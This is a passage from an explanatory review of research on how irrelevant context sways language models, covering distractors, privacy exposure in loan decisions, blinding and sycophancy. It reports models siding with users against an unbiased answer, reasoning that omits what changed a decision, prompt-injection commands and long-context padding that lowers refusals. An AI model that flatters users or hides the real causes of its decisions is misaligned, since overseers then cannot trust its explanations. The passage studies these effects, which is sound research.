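The size of the shift depends a lot on how the text is presented. The setup that produces this formula placed the text after the question and introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image, which flipped 16.5% of answers. Putting the text before the question flipped only 3.7%. The introduction with no text after it flipped 13.5%, so the suggestion that a relevant caption would follow may have changed more answers than the caption itself. The text had a larger effect after a neutral introduction, raising the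 flip rate from 6.7% to 14.5%. The paper also reports a flip rate of 2.3% for what appears to be the same setup that gave 16.5%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that softmax causes the shift. The added text draws some attention away from the picture and the question, which shrinks the original margin, and it adds a bias of its own. This accounts for the shape of the formula, but it also implies that longer passages should shrink the margin more. When the researchers varied the length of the text before the question, the multiplier instead rose slightly, from 0.70 for short passages to 0.74 for long ones. They acknowledge that their account isn't a complete causal explanation. Adding and removing text shows that it shifts the margin, but softmax's role in that shift is still a conjecture.

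### What models learn to expect

Models may also use irrelevant text because most of the text they learned from was relevant. A school arithmetic problem usually needs all the numbers it mentions, a caption usually describes its picture, and someone who pastes a document into a chatbot usually wants to ask about it. A model trained to predict such text would learn to use whatever came before. Later tuning would strengthen this tendency if it rewarded replies that drew on what the user supplied. Wang and colleagues propose a version of this explanation for image-reading models, which may have learned to treat any accompanying text as evidence about the picture.

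This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a large model on text with much more irrelevant material. The closest evidence is an intervention by Yang and colleagues, who trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic problems with and without distractors. The table shows the percentage of new problems on which every step was correct:

| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
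|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training on distractors almost closed the gap without hurting performance on ordinary problems. The improvement was much smaller on problems with distractors that needed more steps than any in training, where accuracy rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore irrelevant quantities, but it doesn't show that other models fail to do so because they lack practice.

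Training also teaches models associations between ideas, and these can affect answers even when the context contains no plausible evidence. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". When told that a man likes koalas, it said his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves. The researchers call this semantic leakage.

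They wrote 109 prompts like these and paired each with a control, such as "He works as a", that left out the irrelevant detail. They checked which of the two completions was closer in meaning to the detail. With no leakage, the completion from the full prompt would be closer about 50% of the time. For GPT-4o, it was closer 77% of the time by one automatic measure of similarity, and all 13 models scored well above 50%. A model could still score 77% if the detail influenced only 54% of its completions and the rest were equally likely to be closer or farther than the control's.

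Comparing the prompts with their controls shows that the added detail changes the answer. The researchers conjecture that this happens because models learn associations in training and apply them too broadly. They suspect that much gender bias arises the same way, as when a model completes "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" and the same sentence about a man with "doctor".

It isn't clear whether tuning a model to follow instructions makes it more distractible. Gonen and colleagues found more leakage in the tuned versions of Llama models than in the originals, and the difference was clear in four of the five pairs. Liu and Chu found the opposite on factual questions. Added statements lowered the accuracy of three untuned models by 14 to 32 points on average, but that of their tuned versions by only 5 to 15. Both comparisons are correlational, because tuning changes many things at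 once. The results may differ because a tuned model can look for the right answer to a factual question, whereas an open-ended prompt such as "He works as a" has no right answer, so a model trained to be helpful may use the only detail it has.

### Does longer reasoning help?

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affects models' answers to very easy questions. They told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors, and asked how many fruits it had. In one version the distractors were statements about things like probabilities, and in the other they were snippets of computer code.

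With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the statements and about 80% with the code. It often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and got the question wrong. The researchers also noticed that models tried to use all the information in the prompt, which fits the explanation from training.

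OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the statements, though it also reasoned less. It became more accurate with the code when the researchers asked it to reason more. On GSM-IC, the school arithmetic test with one irrelevant sentence per problem, longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy.

The evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy is stronger for Claude than for DeepSeek R1. Claude got worse when the researchers intervened by asking it to reason for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones, but only when the researchers let it choose how long to reason. This correlation doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more before it gives a wrong answer.

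Lee and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, sorting five answers to each question by length. With distractors written to resemble the task, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark they compared. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this pattern, since each comparison is between answers to the same question, but early confusion could still explain it.

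Reasoning did help after made-up words and in emergency triage. The difference may come from how plausible the irrelevant text was, but no experiment has varied plausibility while keeping the model and questions the same.

Extra computation can also be used to check the reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to score partial solutions, using examples spoiled by distractors or wrong arithmetic, and continued only the highest-scoring ones. This raised the best version of Llama-3.2-1B from 18.6% to 24.2% on problems with more steps than any in training, but added only 1.5 points on problems of familiar length.

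## Is exposure a hazard even when nothing leaks?

A private note can change a model's decision about someone without appearing in the reply. Most privacy tests would miss this, because they check what a model discloses. The person suffers the same harm whether or not anyone learns the secret, so exposure can be a hazard without a leak. It is harder to say whether this is a problem of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend) or an ordinary engineering fault.

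### What privacy tests look for

Many privacy tests for language models draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. A woman who tells her doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to tell a midwife but not a bank. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) describes several such tests. ConfAIde checks whether models share information in line with these norms. PrivacyLens extends the check to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. CIMemories covers stored profiles and specifies which details the model may disclose for each task.

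Other tests rely on data minimisation, the principle that a system should handle only the personal data its task requires. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to web agents. By its definition, an agent may use its user's social security number to file taxes but not to buy groceries. The test contains 246 tasks set on working copies of a forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each task comes with an invented email, chat or document that mixes the necessary information with private details. In one, the user wanted the agent to comment on a proposed code change. The chat it read also mentioned that a colleague would soon be away, and the agent included this in its comment.

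The definition covers any unnecessary use of private information, but the test records a failure only when a private detail appears in the text of an action, such as a post or a form entry. An agent that chose a different product because of the user's illness would pass if it never mentioned the illness.

This affects how the remedies compare. In one, GPT-4o first removed whatever the task didn't need from the user's data, and the agent saw only the result. In another, the agent read everything, but its instructions told it not to reveal irrelevant details and showed it examples. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent, reading web pages as text:

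| Remedy | Tasks with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 43.5% |
| Filtering the data first | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Privacy instructions | 8.1% | 39.8% |

The researchers call filtering ineffective, though it more than halved the leaks and reduced task completion about as much as the privacy instructions did. Filtering also prevented the removed information from influencing the agent, a benefit the test doesn't measure. An agent given privacy instructions still read all of that information. A test of influence might therefore favour the filter, but the researchers didn't run one.

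PDC-Bench tests for subtler disclosures. One model, told to keep a person's occupation private, wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs", which identifies a special-education teacher. The benchmark also includes requests for advice on matters such as loans, hiring and housing that can be answered without the person's age, race or ethnicity. Across 11 models, 24% of these answers revealed such a trait, as did 34.6% of the answers about loans. But Fujita and colleagues recorded only whether the answer revealed the trait, not whether the trait changed the advice. A model could therefore pass while treating older applicants worse, as long as it didn't reveal their age, and could fail for mentioning an age it gave no weight.

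### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an assistant to decide on loan applications, and the bank's lending rule is based only on income, debts and repayment history. One applicant once asked the bank's chatbot about parental leave, and the chatbot stored a note that she is pregnant. With that note in its context window, the assistant refuses her a loan it would otherwise have approved. It explains that her debts are high for her income, which is true.

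The letter doesn't mention her pregnancy, so a test like AgentDAM would record no leak. Someone who applied contextual integrity strictly might still object, because information she gave to get advice about leave ended up in a lending decision. Such tests usually check a later step, when the model passes information on.

For the note to have no effect on the decision, the assistant must be equally likely to reach each decision with the note as without it:

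P(decision | application, note) = P(decision | application, no note)

The condition compares probabilities because answers vary from run to run. It must hold for each application separately, since changes in opposite directions could leave the bank's overall approval rate the same even though some applicants lost loans they would otherwise have received.

The condition applies only to information that the lending rule excludes. A record of missed payments ought to change the decision.

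Checking the condition takes a lot of runs. A tester would need about 93 runs with the note and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 50% on one application, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take nearly 10,000 of each. A bank would have to choose a difference small enough to tolerate and test many applications together.

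### How much a decision gives away

When a note influences a decision, the decision reveals a little about the note to anyone who knows the application and how the assistant usually behaves. Suppose the assistant refuses a certain kind of application with probability 0.5 when the note is present and 0.3 when it is absent, and that half of these applicants have the note. By Bayes' rule, after a refusal the probability of the note is

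P(note | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.625

An approval lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.42. Any difference between the two refusal rates changes this probability at least slightly, so influence always involves some leakage in this statistical sense.

A note can do a lot of harm even when the assistant's decisions reveal very little about it. If only 2% of applicants have the note, a refusal raises the probability that an applicant has it from 2% to 3.3%, which is far too low to conclude that the applicant is pregnant. But the assistant refuses 20 more of every 100 applicants with the note than it would if they didn't have it. The size of the leak also depends on how often someone can observe the assistant. If a person thought the note was as likely to be there as not, then submitted the same application ten times and got five refusals, they would be about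 70% sure it was there, provided the decisions were independent.

Information can also leak without influencing the decision. Suppose the assistant approves a loan that it would have approved anyway, and congratulates the applicant on her pregnancy in the approval letter. Anyone else who reads the letter learns that she is pregnant. Checking whether the information changed the decision would miss this disclosure, so the wording needs to be checked too.

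Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that ordinary replies can carry statistical traces of secrets in the context even when the model correctly refuses to reveal them. They argue that a private memory has already escaped its proper boundary once it shapes an unrelated reply, even if no one can read the memory from that reply. They think a defence would have to make the model's output nearly independent of the secret. This is the same condition as for the loan decision, but it is much harder to meet for a whole reply.

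### No command to disobey

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some instructions priority over others so that a command hidden in a web page doesn't override the user's request. This training should help if a page orders the model to book Hotel B regardless of the user's wishes, but it doesn't help with a review that praises Hotel B's lobby. As Zheng and colleagues point out, such a passage contains no competing instruction to reject. The model can keep to the user's task and answer in the right format while the review changes which hotel it favours.

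People who consider exposure an alignment hazard can fairly argue that this leaves a gap in a major safeguard, but the gap doesn't show that the model is pursuing the wrong goal. When irrelevant reviews led models to the wrong product in the shopping tasks, the models failed to follow the user's instruction to find the cheapest suitable one, just as they would have if they had made a mistake comparing two prices.

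The argument is stronger for choices with no right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol shifted by nearly 50 percentage points after reports of failure at other workplaces, without breaking any rule the user had stated. A user who saw only the cautious recommendation would have had no reason to question it.

### Explanations that omit the cause

The bank could correct the decision if the assistant wrote that it had refused the loan because of the pregnancy, but a model's reasoning may omit what changed its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported this problem, and the hiring experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 showed it again.

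Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that searches for such omissions automatically. A language model suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style, and for each factor creates two versions of each application that differ in it. The system then counts how often the tested model's decision changes and checks whether the model cites the factor in its reasoning. Even saying that religion played no part counts as citing it.

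The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions with different information about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In the published example, the applicant's finances are the same in both versions, but the model treats the level of debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

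In some of the remaining 87.6%, the reasoning was right not to cite religion, because the model judged each version only once and some decisions changed by chance. The reported significance level implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. If chance caused all 130, it probably caused about as many changes in the other direction, leaving around 90 that religion caused. These would make up about a quarter of the changes, twice the share in which the reasoning cited religion. Even on this generous assumption, the reasoning omitted religion in at least half of the cases where religion changed the decision.

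This result doesn't show how often explanations omit causes in general, because the system is designed to find omissions. It discards any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the changed decisions, and it discarded many. For the bank, the result means only that a sensible explanation based on the applicant's debts isn't evidence that the pregnancy note had no effect.

### Safety tests in short contexts

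A developer might test a model's refusals by sending it one short dangerous request at a time. After release, the model may receive the same request in the middle of a long task, surrounded by 100,000 tokens of other material. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether refusals change under these conditions. They gave four models harmful tasks that take several steps with tools, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding in the main comparison.

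When the padding consisted of random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested.

A refusal rate measured in a short test may therefore not hold in a long context, but this doesn't mean long contexts make models more dangerous. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it was less able to carry out the harmful ones too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. All four models are old, and real contexts rarely consist of random tokens.

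Even a short question on its own isn't a neutral test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or saving 100 dogs. The models answered each question either by itself or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The ratio of two such values is an exchange rate, such as how much money a model treats as equivalent to a life.

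For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for some world regions. It did so for six of seven regions in the school essay setting, two in the video script, and none in the other three settings. A safety test using only the bare question would have missed this. The bare question was also a poor guide to the average, since only the Reddit rankings differed more from those in the other settings.

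These figures make the models' values look less stable than they were. The factor of 2.47 is for the two most extreme settings, while any two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios can also vary widely when one of the values is close to zero. The models ranked all 50 outcomes in nearly the same order in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96.

The setting may also have been relevant, since a model helping someone write a Reddit post might choose what a Reddit user would be likely to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Whichever explanation is right, the result gives developers a good reason to test models in the settings where people will use them.

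### Power over what a model reads

An assistant that searches the web depends on other systems to choose what it reads. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether that choice alone can influence decisions. The experiments used a pool of invented posts for and against remote work, each unremarkable by itself. A model read a selection that favoured one side and then chose a workplace policy.

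After seeing a selection of posts that mostly favoured offices, the small model Llama 3.2 3B chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. After a balanced selection, it chose a remote-first policy every time. Changing only the order of a balanced selection had no clear effect. In a wider test of seven families of open models, the effect ranged from large to almost none. Warning the models that an untrusted system had selected the posts didn't reliably reduce it.

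This is a serious security concern because whoever runs a search engine or recommends posts could influence many assistants' decisions without writing a false statement or hiding a command. A filter that examines each post separately would find nothing wrong. However, these posts weren't irrelevant as defined earlier. Arguments about remote work are relevant to a remote-work policy, and Usman notes that models are supposed to update on relevant evidence. The models' error was to treat a one-sided selection as representative, even after a warning. The evidence also comes from a single topic, and one of the tested models wrote the posts.

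### The case for an ordinary fault

Zheng and colleagues describe their results as a challenge for reliability. A model misled by a hotel review needs correction or better context, but it isn't pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's. In their experiments, the models' judgments shifted in whichever direction the reports pointed, not consistently toward one outcome.

Harmful text in the context doesn't necessarily make a model behave badly in general, either. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented harmful advice to a model merely as documents. In the main test, fewer than 1% of the model's answers to a broad set of other questions were misaligned. This is reassuring about broad misalignment in the model tested, but it is little evidence about the loan decision, because a model could answer all those questions acceptably and still treat pregnant applicants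 worse.

Average effects on strong models can also be small. Made-up words barely changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy, and ChatGPT's memory only slightly changed the slant of its election answers. Usman found that the longer one-sided selections had no statistically significant effect on three versions of GPT-5.6 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

But results like these depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three versions in Codex, and it also shifted the most after the reports of failure, though with reasoning switched off. Usman used only 20 selections per condition and warns that finding no significant effect doesn't prove the models are robust. Small effects also matter when they always go the same way. A gap of 3.7 percentage points in loan approvals means 3,700 loans for every 100,000 applicants.

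Another objection is that sensitivity to context makes models useful. An assistant that ignored all added text couldn't use a correction, a new document or a user's stated preference. This is a good argument against making models less responsive to everything, but it doesn't justify the refused loan, because the condition for harmless exposure applies only to information that the rule excludes.

The PersistBench results also suggest that models may be able to ignore irrelevant notes without getting much worse at using relevant ones. The objection is stronger when people disagree about what is relevant. A developer can't train a model to ignore a patient's sex in a particular case if doctors disagree about whether it matters.

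### What turns on the label

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "misaligned". If it means failing to do what users and developers intend, the lending assistant is misaligned, but so is any model that makes an arithmetic mistake. If it means pursuing goals nobody intended, none of these experiments shows misalignment.

The evidence fits a position between these two. Exposure effects probably have the same kinds of causes as other errors, but they can be more dangerous than scattered mistakes because they often push many decisions in the same direction, and someone else may be able to choose the text that causes them. They can also be harder to notice than an arithmetic error, because each decision may come with a plausible explanation. The refusal letter looks suspicious only when compared with the approval that the applicant would otherwise have received.

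Whether a team calls exposure a reliability fault or a safety hazard affects what it measures. A team that treats it as a reliability fault might track the overall error rate and release the assistant once the rate is low enough. If 2% of applicants have a pregnancy note and the note causes 20 extra refusals per 100 of them, the bank's overall refusal rate rises by only 0.4 points, which the team could easily miss. A team that treats exposure as a safety hazard would be more likely to compare decisions with and without the note, look for a consistent direction, and test the assistant on text that someone had picked for its effect.

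The label can also affect who takes responsibility for exposure. A bank may expect the model's developer to solve an alignment problem, while the developer may leave a reliability fault in the bank's product to the bank. In the loan example both could act, since the bank controls which notes reach the lending assistant and the developer controls how the model is trained to treat them.

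## Can a model be told to ignore something, or must it never see it?

Telling a model to ignore a detail can make it treat different groups more alike, but often doesn't produce the decision it would have made without the detail. Asking a copy of the model that never receives the detail is the reliable way to get that decision. The best evidence for this comes from two older models. Some newer models are much better at ignoring information when told to, though in a few, changing the prompt's layout can undo this.

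In experiments so far, instructions helped with stray sentences in arithmetic problems, only partly reduced the influence of reports from other workplaces, and failed to prevent racial gaps in hiring once the prompt became realistic. The hiring tests mostly compared groups with each other, so they couldn't show whether a model given such an instruction decides as it would if it didn't know the applicant's race.

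### The same decision without race or gender

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) makes that comparison with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, for 520 prompts in total. The researchers also wrote a redacted version of each decision, which deleted race and gender and replaced "he" or "she" with "they", and the model's answer to this version is its blind decision.

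Christian and Mazor adapted the decisions from the set that Tamkin and colleagues had used to test Claude 2.0. They found that the language model that wrote the original prompts had often changed more than the person's traits. Of 1,890 groups of prompts that should have differed only by race, just 161 did. A 60-year-old military recruit was described as "elderly" in the white woman's version and "young" in the Black woman's. Some of the bias that Tamkin and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the wording. Christian and Mazor instead wrote one template for each decision and changed only the traits and the grammar that depended on them.

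They measured answers by the log odds of "yes", as Tamkin and colleagues had. On this scale, 0 means a 50% probability of "yes", 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. For each of the 520 prompts, they took the absolute difference between the log odds with race and gender and the log odds without them, then averaged these differences. The average is zero only if including race and gender doesn't change the log odds for any prompt.

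The scale stretches differences near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6, as much as going from 50% to 99%, but would rarely change a decision. A large distance therefore shows that the model failed to reproduce its blind answer, but it doesn't measure how many people would get a different decision.

### Three instructions and a rewrite

The researchers tried telling the models not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to give the answer they would have given if they didn't know them. They also tried redacting the case within the same conversation. The table shows the average distance from the blind decision:

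| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| If you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Redacted in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1's distance of 3.85 means that adding race and gender typically multiplied or divided the odds of "yes" by about 47. All three instructions increased the distance in both models. The worst was asking the model what it would have decided if it didn't know race and gender, which made "yes" much more likely, particularly when the blind answer was "no".

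Differences between groups mostly shrank under the instructions but didn't disappear. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two of them.

In some individual decisions, the bias reversed. In the scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first gave men about twice women's odds of a "yes". When asked what it would have decided without knowing whether the applicant was a man or a woman, it gave men about one-seventh of women's odds. Qwen went from slightly favouring women to favouring men after it was told not to discriminate. The researchers picked this example from 65 decisions, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

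The researchers showed the model the full case and, in the same conversation, asked it to rewrite the case without race or gender. They supplied a correct rewrite as the model's own reply, so poor redaction can't explain the result. Then they told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to judge only the rewrite. Differences between groups were no longer statistically significant in either model, but decisions were nearly twice as far from the blind decision as under the ordinary prompt for GPT-4.1, and nearly three times as far for Qwen.

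Knowledge of race and gender may not explain all of that gap. The blind answers apparently followed an ordinary yes-or-no request, while the others followed a special instruction or a longer conversation, which could shift a model's answers by itself. In the conversation with the rewrite, GPT-4.1 moved toward "yes" and Qwen toward "no", which looks more like an effect of the format than of race. Using the same instructions on cases that never mentioned race or gender would separate the two causes, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

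### Treating groups alike and deciding as if blind

An instruction can reduce bias between groups and still move answers away from the blind ones. Suppose a model that doesn't know an applicant's race would approve a certain loan 30% of the time. These are its approval rates when it does know:

| Prompt | White applicant | Black applicant | Gap between groups | Average distance from the blind rate |
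|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 5 points |
| With an instruction | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 50 points |

The instruction produced equal treatment, but the bank's lending policy is now far looser than it would be if race were deleted from the form.

Agreement with the blind decision is the more demanding goal. If the model's answer to every version of a case is within 5 points of the blind one, no two answers can be more than 10 points apart. But answers that are equal across versions can be any distance from the blind one.

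An audit that only compares groups can't detect a general shift of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues checked that Claude's answers under anti-bias instructions still correlated with its original ones, but the correlation would be just as high if every answer moved toward "yes" by the same amount.

How much a general shift matters depends on the decision. If the shift leaves the ranking intact, an employer with ten vacancies can raise the cut-off and hire the same ten people. A parole board decides each case separately, so the same shift would change who goes free. The blind decision is also not always right. The 65 questions have no answer key, and matching the blind answer is a sensible goal only where race and gender should make no difference.

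### Asking a copy that never saw the detail

Blinding means leaving a decision to a model instance that never receives the information in question. People can't blind themselves to something they already know, but a model can put the question to a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the full case and an instruction, such as to ignore race and gender.
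2. It writes a new prompt that leaves those details out.
3. The tool sends the prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which has none of the earlier conversation.
4. The copy answers, and the first model reads the answer.
5. The first model gives the user a final decision, which may follow the copy's answer or overrule it.

The models had a short description of the tool and could choose when to use it. The table shows how often they did:

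| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender absent from the case | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 3% | 0% |
| Don't discriminate | 0% | 1% |
| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| If you didn't know | 35% | 8% |

Both models used the tool mainly when told to answer as if they didn't know something, which is when using it makes sense. Even then, they usually answered without it.

Some of the redacted prompts also revealed the person's gender. GPT-4.1 left a "he" or "she" in 33% of its prompts when told to ignore race and gender, and in 18% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them, though it never stated either trait outright in either case. Qwen left such pronouns in 78% and 65% of its prompts, and sometimes stated the person's race or gender outright. Some prompts gave the facts but left out the question, as if the copy had been following the conversation.

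To find out what the models would do with a properly blind answer, the researchers took over the redaction. They showed each model a "yes" or "no" from its copy, as if the model had asked for it, and measured the final answer. The overall chance of a "yes" is then

P(yes) = b × P(yes | copy answers yes) + (1 − b) × P(yes | copy answers no)

where b is the copy's own chance of answering "yes". Suppose b is 80%, and the first model answers "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" and 10% of the time after a "no". The result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%, close to the blind rate.

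Both models followed their copies in the great majority of cases. Under all three instructions, following them brought the models' decisions closer to the blind decision than the ordinary prompt did, and no significant differences between groups remained.

These results apply when the model always consults its copy and the redaction is always correct. When models could choose whether to consult the copy, they did so in at most about a third of cases. Developers should therefore have software call the copy every time. If the software also does the redacting, developers can use the copy's answer directly, since it can't depend on the deleted details. If the answer is passed back to the first model, those details could affect the final answer, though this step also shows when the two disagree.

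*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a tool that replaces names in a dataset before the model reads it, keeps the numbers, units and dates, and restores the names in the response. It also produces a prompt with the names left in, so that users can compare the two answers.

### Taking the user's side

In a second experiment on sycophancy, Christian and Mazor tested whose side a model takes in an argument. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning up after cooking. In every version, the model read a full account from each person and had to say whom it sided with. Only the labels and the order of the accounts changed, so either account could be "my side" or "their side".

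Labelling a position as the user's own raised its log odds by an average of 16.1 for Qwen, which leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, and 9.3 for GPT-4.1, which leaned against the user in a minority of them. Instructions didn't remove this bias. Qwen's stayed above 11 under all of them. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when the researchers told it to ignore which side was the user's or to answer as if it didn't know. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user by an average of 5.9.

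The blind version replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and again showed each model its copy's answer. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it hadn't. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, which is inconsistent with these figures because it is lower than both.) Some bias toward the user remained, but much less than with any instruction alone.

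The researchers conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased answer available and overruled it in the user's favour. The evidence doesn't fully support this. GPT-4.1 overruled the copy 24% of the time when the copy's answer went against the user, but also 17% of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user, which flattery can't explain. The 7-point difference shows that the label still had an effect. But the label was in the context window along with the copy's answer, so it could have shifted the final choice in the same way as before, without any intention to please.

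The researchers' claim that the method makes bias easier to see is better supported. Each overruled answer leaves a record, so a developer can count how many of them favour the user.

When the models could choose whether to use the tool in these disputes, they used it poorly. Qwen almost never called it. GPT-4.1 called it roughly 20 to 70% of the time, most often when it had no instruction to be impartial. The prompts sent to the copy often left out information it needed.

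### Replacing the trait at random

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) describes an earlier method, out-of-context prompting, that also keeps the original text from the model that makes the decision. A model rewrites a text to hide a trait, such as a person's gender. A program then picks a gender at random, the model writes it into the text, and a separate prompt asks for a decision about the result. The process can run several times, with the most common answer used as the final one. The random gender may still influence each answer, but because it is unrelated to the person's real gender, it shouldn't favour men or women overall.

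They tested the method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and telling from a biography whether someone was a nurse or a surgeon. It reduced the gap between groups in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. The best of six anti-bias instructions reduced the gap in 14 and step-by-step reasoning in 13, about what chance would produce. The method changed the F1 score by no more than 0.05 on average and 0.10 in the worst case.

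The rewriting model also has to know what to keep the same. In most of the tests, this was the correct answer, such as the person's real occupation. A user wouldn't know the answer, so the researchers let the model guess it from the original text. The guess could bring back some of the bias the method should remove, but the gaps still shrank.

Cotta and Maddison also define the difference between treating groups alike and treating each individual the same. Let Ŷ(z) be the model's answer when the trait is z. Groups get equal treatment if, for any two values z and z′ and any answer y,

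P(Ŷ(z) = y) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y)

The stricter condition is that each individual's answer stays the same when the trait changes, or Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′). Out-of-context prompting doesn't guarantee this, because it can assign different random traits to two otherwise identical people, who may then get different answers. In tests on prompts like the one about a man who likes koalas, answers that didn't depend on the irrelevant detail generally became more common as the rewriting model received more information about what to preserve, but they never covered every prompt. Complete redaction comes closer, since the prompts for two people who differ only in the deleted trait are identical.

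### Pretending not to know

Christian and Mazor compare the models' failure to hindsight bias in people. Someone who knows how an event turned out can't accurately judge what they would have expected beforehand. In the psychological studies Christian and Mazor cite, people failed at this even when told to correct for the bias, and they also struggled to pretend not to know something when they had an incentive to do so. The nearest human equivalent of a fresh copy of the model is a colleague who doesn't know the outcome, but a colleague may have different judgment.

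A fresh copy helps only with information in the context window, because it has the same training as the original. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what anyone could have known before January 2023. The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, and they forecast those events better than events from after their training ended. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. Asking for written reasoning didn't close the rest, even though almost none of the reasoning mentioned anything after the January 2023 cutoff.

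Models released since GPT-4.1 can be much better at ignoring information in the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as game characters who couldn't hear or understand part of the conversation. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what the mechanics said. Zhang measured how often the replies revealed the fact the character couldn't know. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang then subtracted the rate at which the replies named a fact from another version of the scene.

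The result for 11 open models was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot, although most of them could correctly state what the character had perceived. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition, and its score in another condition fell from 26 to 3 with more reasoning.

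Some of this success depended on the format. When Zhang changed the layout, the character description and other parts of the prompt in a related test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1. Removing from the prompt whatever the character couldn't perceive lowered the open models' average from 60.7 points to zero.

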